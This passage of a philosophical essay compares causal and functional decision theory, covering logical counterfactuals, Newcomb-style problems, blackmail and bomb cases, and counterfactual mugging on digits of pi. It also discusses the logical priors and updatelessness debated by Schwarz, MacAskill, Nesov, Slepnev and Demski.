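Whenever endorsing L would be right, denying it would be right too. The second counterfactual is therefore at least as probable as the first, so CDT permits her to deny L however strong her evidence for L is.

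Williamson and Sandgren reply that the theory of counterfactuals is at fault. If we use "L is true" and "L is false" as the dependency hypotheses, endorsing L has an expected utility of 0.99 and denying it 0.01. This is a natural choice, since everyone agrees that she can't influence the laws. Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to justify this choice.

One option is to allow impossible worlds, an idea Williamson and Sandgren take from Daniel Nolan. In the nearest world where the scientist denies L, the past is the same and L is still true, although together they rule out her denial. To stop every proposition from being true in such a world, Williamson and Sandgren say that a world is further from ours the more impossibilities it contains. A world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is quite near ours, while a world where everything is true is very far away. With this change,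 "if I endorsed L, I would be right" is true exactly when L is true.

The other way uses rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible world. If the scientist is betting on whether *this* world obeys L, imagining a world where she acts differently doesn't change what the bet is about. Williamson and Sandgren admit that this fails in cases designed to exclude rigid designators, so for those cases they require the states to be independent of the acts.

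Other causal theorists have changed different parts of the theory. Calum McNamara argues that the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context, and that CDT should use the reading that captures an act's causal consequences. Boris Kment responds to a related problem, in which CDT seems to recommend betting on something impossible. He judges an act by the possible worlds where the agent performs it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is.

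When the agents are programs, these replies do not clearly favor either side. With impossible worlds, a causal theorist can defend all four cells of the table, including the one where an agent runs S, S returns "one box" and she takes both boxes. FDT needs a different kind of impossible world, where S has a different output and the predictor's copy still matches it. So even if we accept impossible worlds, we still have to decide which kind is nearer to the actual world.

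Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by arguing that if it makes no sense for an agent to control the output of a function, because that output can have only one value, then it makes no sense for a deterministic agent to control her act either. The comparison is fair to a point, but the agent could have acted differently if the past or the laws had been different, whereas there is no possible world where a function has a different output on the same input.

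### Calculators on Mars and Venus

Yudkowsky argues for putting mathematical facts into a causal graph using an example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. If you know the exact physical state of each before it starts, then by the causal Markov condition, seeing the Mars calculator's display shouldn't change what you expect the Venus calculator to display, because you already know the causes of both. But if you haven't done the multiplication and you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will expect the Venus calculator to show the same number.

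If somebody sends one copy of a letter to Mars and another to Venus, opening one tells you what is in the other. Before you open it, you are uncertain about an earlier physical event, the writing of the letter. With the calculators, by contrast, you know all the relevant physical facts and lack only the answer to the multiplication. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the unknown result, with an arrow to each display.

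In some ways this node behaves like an ordinary cause. Suppose three calculators, whose transistors sometimes fail, show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086. You would treat the displays as evidence about the true product, like three thermometer readings of the same temperature, and you would expect a fourth calculator to show 56,088.

The example is good evidence that a logically uncertain agent needs some way to represent the connection between the displays, whereas a logically omniscient agent would already know the product and have nothing to explain. But a table of joint probabilities would represent the connection equally well. The arrows add a claim about what the displays would show if the product were different, and observing calculators can't test that claim. Yudkowsky (2010) recognises part of this distinction in *Timeless Decision Theory* when he says that one can use his diagrams without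 accepting his decision rule.

### Intervening on the algorithm

TDT treats the agent's own decision like the product of 123 and 456. She knows, at least roughly, what calculation she is carrying out, but she doesn't yet know its result. She proceeds in three steps:

1. She takes into account what she knows about the starting state of her deliberation. This screens off earlier influences on her choice, such as her upbringing.
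2. For each act, she sets the node for the result of her deliberation to that act and follows the arrows to everything that depends on it, including copies and simulations of her.
3. She performs the act with the highest expected utility.

FDT has the same structure. In simplified notation, the two causal formulas are

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(my act = a)) × U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(my function's output = a)) × U(o)

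where "do" is Pearl's operation of setting a variable and recalculating whatever lies downstream. *Cheating Death in Damascus* condenses the difference into the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action".

An FDT agent's function takes her beliefs and her graph as inputs, and the graph must contain a node for that function's output. The graph must therefore refer to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless, because the agent only needs a name for the output and doesn't need to know its value in advance.

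The clearest application is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Lewis showed that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and a causal agent reasons the same way in both. It defects because defecting gains it $1,000 whatever its twin does. Its twin also defects, so each gets $1,000. In the FDT agent's graph, one node determines both moves. Setting it to "cooperate" gives each program $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives each $1,000, so both cooperate.

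The agent doesn't have to be sure that the other player is a twin. Let *p* be its credence that the two programs are identical, and suppose that otherwise the other player's move is independent of its own. If the programs are identical and the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates too, so the agent gets $1,000,000 instead of the nothing it would get for cooperating alone. Defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other player does. The expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is therefore *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so with these payoffs the agent should cooperate whenever *p* is above 0.1%.

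An evidential agent would also cooperate with its twin, so this case doesn't distinguish FDT from EDT. Yudkowsky distinguishes them with a variant of the smoking case. Of people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. But a gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing, and chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among those without it. The gene doesn't contain a copy or model of anyone's deliberation, so no arrow runs from the output node to the gene, and a TDT agent chews gum.

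Yudkowsky supports this distinction by asking what a causal agent would commit to in advance. Before the predictor examined her, she would commit to taking one box, because this would cause the predictor to put the million in it. She would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum. The two problems do differ in this way, but a causal theorist can explain the difference without TDT, since an early commitment causes the prediction and a later choice does not.

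*Cheating Death in Damascus* puts more pressure on CDT with a case of Ahmed's. Death, who predicts people perfectly, has already decided whether to look for you in Damascus or Aleppo, and you die if you go to the same city. You value your life at $1,000. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict, and let it choose the city. If *q* is your credence that Death is in Damascus, the causal calculation gives

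- Stay in Damascus: (1 − q) × $1,000
- Go to Aleppo: q × $1,000
- Buy the coin: $500 − $1 = $499

Whatever *q* is, a causal agent values at least one of staying and going at $500 or more, so she won't buy the coin. She then dies for certain, as she knew she would, although the coin would have given her an even chance of survival. An FDT agent's graph has an arrow from her output to Death's location, so she values both staying and going at $0 and buys the coin. I find this more troubling for CDT than Newcomb's problem, because a defender of CDT can't reply that the predictor is rewarding people for being irrational.

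Schwarz replies that most causal theorists don't think CDT gets such cases wrong. They can say that Death is already in one of the two cities and that tossing a coin can't make either city safer.

### What FDT takes as given

Pearl's operation requires a graph, and FDT assumes that somebody has supplied one. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their formula with an operator called "true", which would revise the agent's probabilities to fit any mathematical statement, including a false one. They say they don't know how to define this operator, and replace it with a graph of what depends on what. They think that finding a way to draw such graphs is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and aren't sure that Pearl's framework can provide one.

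Yudkowsky complained that CDT's counterfactuals came "as mana from heaven". FDT is more vulnerable to the same complaint, because researchers can test causal graphs by experiment, but nobody can make a function return a different output on the same input to see what happens.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly concedes that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of non-trivial logical counterfactuals. On Lewis's account, any counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true. So if S returns "one box", the account makes true both "if S had returned 'two boxes', the opaque box would be empty" and "if S had returned 'two boxes', the opaque box would hold the million". FDT needs the second to be false. The paper also says that FDT needs a theory of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, since few predictors run exact copies of the agent's algorithm.

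Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty of reasoning from impossible suppositions "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that supposition may well be contradictory. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, so they may just be exploring a possibility they haven't ruled out. An FDT agent who has already worked out that she will take one box must still say what would have happened if her function had returned "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a better, more modest defence, which is that an agent doesn't need a theory of all impossible suppositions. She only needs to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change, and people answer those fairly well.

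Schwarz suggests avoiding the impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is true of some possible people. This works well for a predictor who has studied her, since the predictor would have seen a different kind of person. It works less well for a twin on the far side of the universe who independently runs the same program. If the agent had been a different kind of person, the twin would presumably have stayed the same, so she would have no reason to cooperate.

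### Objections from Schwarz and MacAskill

Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he published his criticisms after the editors rejected it. Several concern what happens to an agent's probabilities when she supposes something impossible:

- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, a different output would imply that the box was empty, that it was full and that it contained a round square.
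- The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that her function does not have the supposed output. Her revised credences therefore break the probability axioms. Joyce's representation theorem requires coherent suppositions, so Schwarz doubts that it applies to FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim.
- If FDT had given a different answer to this problem, it might also have given different answers to others. Unless the agent holds those fixed, she could choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act somewhere else.

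A defender could answer the second point by saying that limited agents are incoherent anyway, as Seidenfeld and colleagues argue, but could then no longer rely on Joyce's theorem. The third point seems harder to answer, because the answer requires a detail of the graph that neither paper on FDT supplies.

Schwarz also thinks that FDT gives "insane recommendations". Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay a small sum, and you will never face a similar threat again. Schwarz says you should obviously pay, and that it is irrelevant that people who refuse are blackmailed less often. Yudkowsky and Soares would have you refuse if refusing is cheaper on average for agents like you. In their example, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Agents who refuse lose $900 on average, while agents who pay are always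 blackmailed and lose $1,000. But once the threat has arrived, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying.

The two sides are therefore using different tests. FDT agents do better on average if we include those who never receive a letter, and CDT agents do better if we compare only those who have already received one. Schwarz admits he can't prove his test is the right one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem they know of, where a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. Schwarz answers that causal theorists won't call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

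In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist unhappily than not at all. Under FDT, you should therefore have children. A commenter objected that this leads to a regress, because your father's choice would have depended on his father's in the same way, and some ancestor must have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he had meant only that your father probably followed FDT, so the case is possible, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it.

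The same commenter argued more generally that FDT does worse only in situations that are impossible if the predictor is perfect, or improbable if it is merely reliable. Another defender, on LessWrong, suggested that a person who receives the blackmail letter and refuses to pay may exist only hypothetically, in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical. This seems right if the blackmailer only reasons about him, but it is less clear if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation.

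Schwarz offers another explanation of why cooperation seems attractive. Suppose twin prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose also that each cares as much about the other's sentence as her own. If the other stays silent, their combined sentence is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, it is ten years either way. A causal agent who cares about her twin therefore has good reason to stay silent. Schwarz would build successful agents by changing what they value and leaving CDT alone. But this doesn't help the selfish agents in the original problem.

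In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill also objects that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours and only the notation differs. The physical process is the same on both readings, but applying FDT seems to require knowing which reading is correct, since that determines whether the two calculators' outputs depend on the same function.

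A defender of FDT can answer that the calculators needn't run the same algorithm, because both displays depend on the same product, one of them by way of a minus sign. This answers MacAskill's example, but FDT still needs a rule about which translations count, because with a complicated enough translation we could read almost any physical process as a copy of the agent's deliberation.

MacAskill's best-known case resembles the blackmail. You must take one of two boxes. Taking the right one costs $100, and taking the left one is free, but you can see a bomb in it. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left box, because agents who would take it almost never find a bomb there and so save $100. MacAskill thinks this can't be the rational choice for someone who can see the bomb.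 Defenders reply, as they do in the blackmail case, that an agent who follows FDT will almost never face this situation. This is a good reason to want to be such an agent before the prediction, but a much weaker reason to take the left box once you can see the bomb.

### Finding causes among mathematical facts

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to supply the missing graph. It starts from the intuition that some mathematical facts cause others. In Newcomb's problem, for example, "my algorithm takes one box" seems to cause "the predictor puts the million in the box", and not the reverse. The article proposes to find these causal arrows as statisticians find ordinary ones, by checking which facts become independent once we know others.

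The calculators show how this might work. For someone who can't do the multiplication, the two displays are correlated until she learns the product, which makes them independent. That fits a graph with arrows from the product to both displays, but it also fits one in which the Mars display causes the product, which causes the Venus display. In the smoking case, time order ruled out the corresponding graph, but mathematical facts don't occur in time order. The article acknowledges that several graphs can fit the same probabilities, but argues that real graphs contain so many facts that some further pattern will probably show when one fact doesn't cause another. This is a reasonable hope, but the article doesn't prove it.

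There is also a problem that ordinary causal inference doesn't have. Once the agent knows that the product is 56,088, her credence in it is 1, so it is independent of everything else she believes and the pattern disappears. To draw the graph, she has to forget what she knows. The article suggests two ways to do this:

- She could return to an earlier state of her beliefs. If she uses a logical inductor, she could take its prices from a day before it had settled the facts in question. But the criterion for logical induction allows the prices on any particular day to be absurd, and she would also need a rule for choosing the day.
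- She could compare the arguments for the two facts. If the shortest argument for A and the shortest for B have parts in common, describing both together takes less space than describing each separately, and she counts the facts as dependent. This works even for facts that she already knows. A commenter pointed out that it may miss negative dependence, because a proof of A can never make B harder to prove.

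Forgetting matters again when the agent intervenes on the graph. The article's example is a problem from Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who can predict your actions will take you to town only if you will pay on arrival. The rescue is worth 1,000 and the payment is 1, so agents who would pay end up with 999 and those who wouldn't get nothing. But once you are in town, you already have the 1,000, so paying seems pointless.

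In an ordinary causal graph, whatever lies downstream of your act is in the future, so you can't have observed it yet. In a graph of logical causes, "I am in town" lies downstream of "my algorithm pays", although you can see that you are in town. The logical version of Pearl's operation therefore has to specify what happens to such observations, as well as whether to cut the arrows that lead into the output node. This gives four options:

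| | Keep observations of downstream facts | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Option 1: doesn't pay the driver | Option 2: pays |
| Leave the incoming arrows | Option 3, which is EDT: doesn't pay | Option 4: pays |

Options 1 and 3 can pay only if the agent has a separate policy of keeping commitments. Options 2 and 4 differ in how they treat the proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no causal effect on whether you die, so neither option makes you forget the proof. Under option 4 you leave the correlation in place and burn the $10, while under option 2 you cut the correlation and keep the money. The article tentatively uses option 2 but says it is unclear which is better. Both options use the same graph, so the graph can't settle the choice between them.

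The full procedure begins with an intuitive guess at a causal graph of the mathematical facts. The agent then checks whether her probabilities show the independences that the graph implies, and revises the graph until they do. The article says that a proper formalisation would eliminate the guess, and that its procedure is closer to how one would analyse a problem by hand. The checks can rule out some graphs, but two people might start with different graphs that both pass. If only one graph has an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the prediction, they will disagree about how many boxes to take.

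## Whether to update on mathematical facts

An FDT agent that has reached town can disregard where it is, because its rescue depends on what its algorithm does. FDT's graph gives it no such reason to disregard a digit of pi, which doesn't depend on anyone's algorithm. Dai's algorithm goes further than FDT by never revising its starting probabilities, whatever it observes. In 2009 Nesov asked whether such an agent should treat a mathematical fact like the result of a coin flip.

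### From a coin to a digit of pi

In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose policy is to pay Omega $100 on heads receives $10,000 on tails, if Omega predicts correctly. Before the toss, this policy is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin has landed heads, paying is worth −$100.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game in which a player wants to hide from her opponent that she has a high card. If she shows every low card because showing it does her no harm, her opponent will know that any card she hides is high. To keep the secret, she must also hide her low cards, even though she would do better to show a low card each time she has one.

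Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega announces that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent who would have paid the $100 for an even digit. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit and has a credence of 0.5 in each answer values the policy of paying at $4,950, as before. After checking the digit, the agent values paying at −$100.

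The sums are the same, but the coin could have landed the other way, while the 10,000th digit is even in every possible world. Nesov thinks this difference should not change the agent's decision.

### What Omega has to work out

The 10,001st digit of pi is 5. If Omega uses that digit, it must decide whether to pay based on what the agent would have done had the digit been even. Running the agent's program won't reveal this if the program calculates the digit, because the result will be odd. Nesov's Omega therefore replaces the result of that calculation with "even" and runs the edited program. Nesov argues that we do the same when we imagine a coin landing differently, changing one piece of knowledge in the agent's mind and keeping the rest.

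A reader asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone could calculate what a program would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that an agent's knowledge of a remote digit comes from one place in its program, whereas facts about small numbers affect everything it does. Editing the agent's knowledge of small numbers would be harder, but he saw no difference in principle. The reader concluded that the question has no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega edits the program. An agent that knew Omega's method would rewrite its own code to suit that method.

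Martín Soto makes a similar complaint in a 2023 draft, which is quoted at length in a later LessWrong thread, *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. He says there is no principled way to find the part of a computation that corresponds to working out the digit. A participant in the thread replied that some part obviously does. This is true of a program with one labelled step, but another program might calculate the digit by several methods and compare the results. Omega would then have to falsify all those results and everything that depends on them.

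Dai suggested that the agent could treat the problem as uncertainty about its own code. When its calculation returns "even", the agent can't tell whether the digit really is even or whether the agent is Omega's edited copy in a world where the digit is odd. If it is the copy, paying earns the original agent $10,000. The agent can therefore pay without believing that a mathematical truth could have been otherwise. The participant in the later thread similarly proposed that the agent should always allow for an error in its calculation, but he wasn't sure what to say about an agent that could hold the whole calculation in its head at once.

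The problem arises even without the editing, so objections to Omega's method don't eliminate it. Suppose that Omega acts before anyone can calculate the digit. It predicts whether the agent will pay $100 if the digit turns out to be even. If it predicts that the agent will, it commits to paying the agent $10,000 if the digit is odd. Later, everyone calculates the digit and finds that it is even. Omega used only an ordinary conditional probability, at a time when it considered both answers possible, but the agent must still decide whether to give up $100 for nothing.

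### The logical prior

Slepnev's post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an agent that will be able to calculate the digit, although its designer can't. The designer would want the agent to pay. But the finished agent may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, and Omega then seems to be asking it for money because 2 + 2 = 4.

To treat the digit like the coin, a UDT agent needs what Slepnev calls a "logical prior", a set of starting weights for mathematical statements that she never revises. She must then keep caring about worlds she has proved impossible. Slepnev compares these weights to the ordinary prior, which he, like Dai, reads as a measure of how much the agent cares about different worlds. The comparison is strained because no version of the agent lives in a world where pi has different digits. With the coin, if all possible worlds are real, an agent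 who pays on heads can say that another version of her is $10,000 richer.

Slepnev nevertheless has an argument that the agent should pay:

1. An AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a program that will face Omega. The program will be able to calculate the digit, and the AI will receive whatever the program wins or loses.
2. The only thing that matters about the program is whether it pays.
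3. The AI is therefore choosing whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. If its credence in each is 0.5, it accepts, and writes a program that pays.

An AI that would refuse after doing the calculation would therefore prefer its successor to follow a different decision theory. Many people who work on UDT regard this as a defect because they want a theory to be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who follows it has no reason to replace it.

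A logical prior shouldn't make the agent ignore calculation altogether. If someone offers it $1 for saying correctly whether the digit is odd or even, it should work out the answer. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev describes a method that he and Christiano devised to get both cases right. The agent considers several mathematical theories, some of them inconsistent, such as Peano arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and Peano arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". In each theory it samples proofs at random, with short proofs more likely, and uses them to estimate the utility of each program it could run. It then runs the program with the highest estimated utility, averaged over the theories.

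For the $1 question, a program that calculates the digit is right in both theories, while a program that always answers "even" is right in only one. For Omega's offer, a program that pays loses $100 in one theory and gains $10,000 in the other. The agent therefore calculates the digit for the $1 question and pays Omega.

Slepnev says this works "given a suitable prior". Someone still has to choose the theories, their weights and how quickly the probability of a proof falls with its length. That rate matters because one of the two theories is inconsistent and so proves every statement, including absurd ones about what each program earns. The method gives sensible answers only if the sensible proofs are short enough to make up most of the sample.

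### Choosing how ignorant to be

An agent can judge its policies for a physical coin from the moment before the toss. Since there is no moment before a mathematical fact becomes true, the agent has to decide how much of what it knows to set aside. In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski asks how many rules of thumb about prime numbers an agent should use when a counterfactual mugging depends on whether a large number is prime.

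The number 1,591 shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 because 1,591 isn't prime, and would have paid $300 had it been prime. With the credences from the earlier discussion of prime numbers, the policy of paying has these values:

| What the agent takes into account | Credence that 1,591 is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the number | 14% | −$44 |
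| Also that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it | 51% | +$104 |
| Also that 37 × 43 = 1,591 | 0% | −$100 |

An agent who ignores everything except the number's size refuses to pay, one who knows a little more pays, and one who knows the factors refuses. The instruction to judge policies from the starting point doesn't determine which of these states of knowledge to use.

Demski wants the agent to be ignorant enough to pay Omega, but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the problem and acts at random. An agent that set aside all its mathematical knowledge couldn't calculate a policy's value or see that Omega's prediction depends on the policy. He finds no clear line between enough ignorance and too much.

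Accuracy cannot settle the matter either. The most accurate credence in a false statement is zero, and an agent whose logical prior assigned zero to "the digit is odd" would never pay. Demski says more generally in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that asking which prior to use with UDT creates a need for some standard for priors beyond accuracy.

Slepnev tried to make the right degree of ignorance precise with an agent that searches only short proofs. Omega, the predictor, reads medium-length proofs, which are enough to show what the agent does, but working out the digit takes a long proof. The agent finds a short proof that paying is worth $9,900 over the two cases together, so it pays. But it can't prove what refusing is worth, because it can't rule out a medium-length proof that Omega never asks for the money. If there were one, "if Omega asks, the agent pays" would be trivially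 true of any agent, and Omega would reward them all. The agent does what Slepnev wanted only because it can't evaluate refusing. He concluded that an agent too weak to work out the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to work out.

Demski thought that a logical inductor might learn from experience that such digits are hard. Slepnev then suggested that the agent spend a short, fixed time choosing a program by the inductor's prices and run it from then on. Demski pointed out that a logical inductor's early prices can be absurd, so the agent might commit to a terrible program. But if it waits for better prices, it may learn the digit. Somebody therefore also has to choose how long the agent waits.

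One natural starting point is what the agent's creator knew. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes that an agent should do whatever its creator would have written down for the situation, given enough time and computing power. This works for the coin, because no amount of computing would have told the creator how it would land. The proposal is ambiguous for a digit of pi, because a creator with enough computing power would have calculated the digit. In his workshop notes, Slepnev has the agent inherit the logical prior of creators who couldn't do the calculation. But creators learn mathematics too, so two agents might fail to make a bargain they would otherwise have made, because their creators fixed their priors at different times.

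A reader of Demski's 2018 post proposed that the agent be uncertain about how Omega chose its question, rather than about logical facts. If Omega picks digits of pi at random and about half of them are odd, paying gains $4,950 per question on average, even for an agent who already knows the digits. If Omega looks for questions that let it collect $100, paying always loses money. This is a sensible way to judge many such offers, and it needs only an ordinary prior about Omega. It doesn't help with a case Slepnev had raised earlier, in which the agent cares about a single world where Omega's program always uses the millionth digit of pi. There is then no random choice of digit to be uncertain about.

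### The case for refusing

One argument for refusing to pay, developed in a reply to Slepnev's 2012 post, is that the agent learns different kinds of thing from observing a coin and from proving a fact about pi. UDT assumes a fixed collection of possible worlds, and by observing the coin the agent learns only which of them it is in. Each policy's value over the whole collection stays the same, so the agent has no reason to change its policy. A proof can show that some of the worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every policy. The reply gives no general rule for such cases, but tentatively concludes that the agent shouldn't pay.

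Repeating the offer makes paying look worse. In Demski's 2024 post, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. At the original probabilities, paying each week is as good a policy as paying the first time, so a UDT agent pays forever and has given up $10,000 after a hundred weeks. Demski then replaces the coin with a binary digit of a mathematical constant, and expects readers who were still willing to pay to feel uneasy.

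His earlier post distinguishes this from cases where an agent itself benefits from ignoring information. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction. If it acts on this knowledge, it will take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque one empty. If it ignores the knowledge, it takes only the opaque box and receives the million. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the gain goes to a version of the agent that the agent no longer believes in, and whether there is any gain overall depends entirely on the prior.

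Refusing to update can also prevent an agent from using what it learns. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent with this prior will refuse Omega's offers on Earth, however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth. An agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior, which will contain many possibilities as strange as this one.

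Demski therefore considers a compromise called Eventual Learning. The agent judges its policies from a starting point that lags behind its present knowledge but keeps moving forward. It pays Omega at first but later stops, because every fact eventually becomes part of its starting point. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this rule, which leaves the length of the lag open.

The main objection to updating, from Slepnev, is that an agent that expects to update has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would keep their own decision theory either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. These results strengthen the case for UDT where their conditions hold, but they don't show that the agent began with the right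 logical prior.

### Commitments the agent has made

An intermediate view is that an agent should pay only if it committed to paying while it was still uncertain. *Operationalizing FDT* allows for this view. Its version of FDT doesn't pay when Omega uses a digit of pi, unless one adds a separate rule about keeping commitments, including those the agent would have made when it knew less.

On the strict version of this view, only commitments the agent actually made count. This version needs no logical prior beyond the agent's credences when it made the commitment. At that time the agent was uncertain about the digit, and the ordinary expected-utility calculation favoured accepting the bet. Slepnev's argument about successor programs supports the strict version but perhaps nothing broader, since the AI in that argument writes the program before it knows the digit.

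The drawback is that two agents with the same beliefs and values may act differently because one of them happened to think about Omega before calculating the digit. For Slepnev, a main attraction of theories like TDT is that they make such advance commitments unnecessary. If an agent also keeps the commitments it would have made, this luck no longer matters, but the agent must again choose which earlier state of ignorance to consult. For a fact as simple as 2 + 2 = 4, the agent may never have understood Omega's offer without already knowing the answer.
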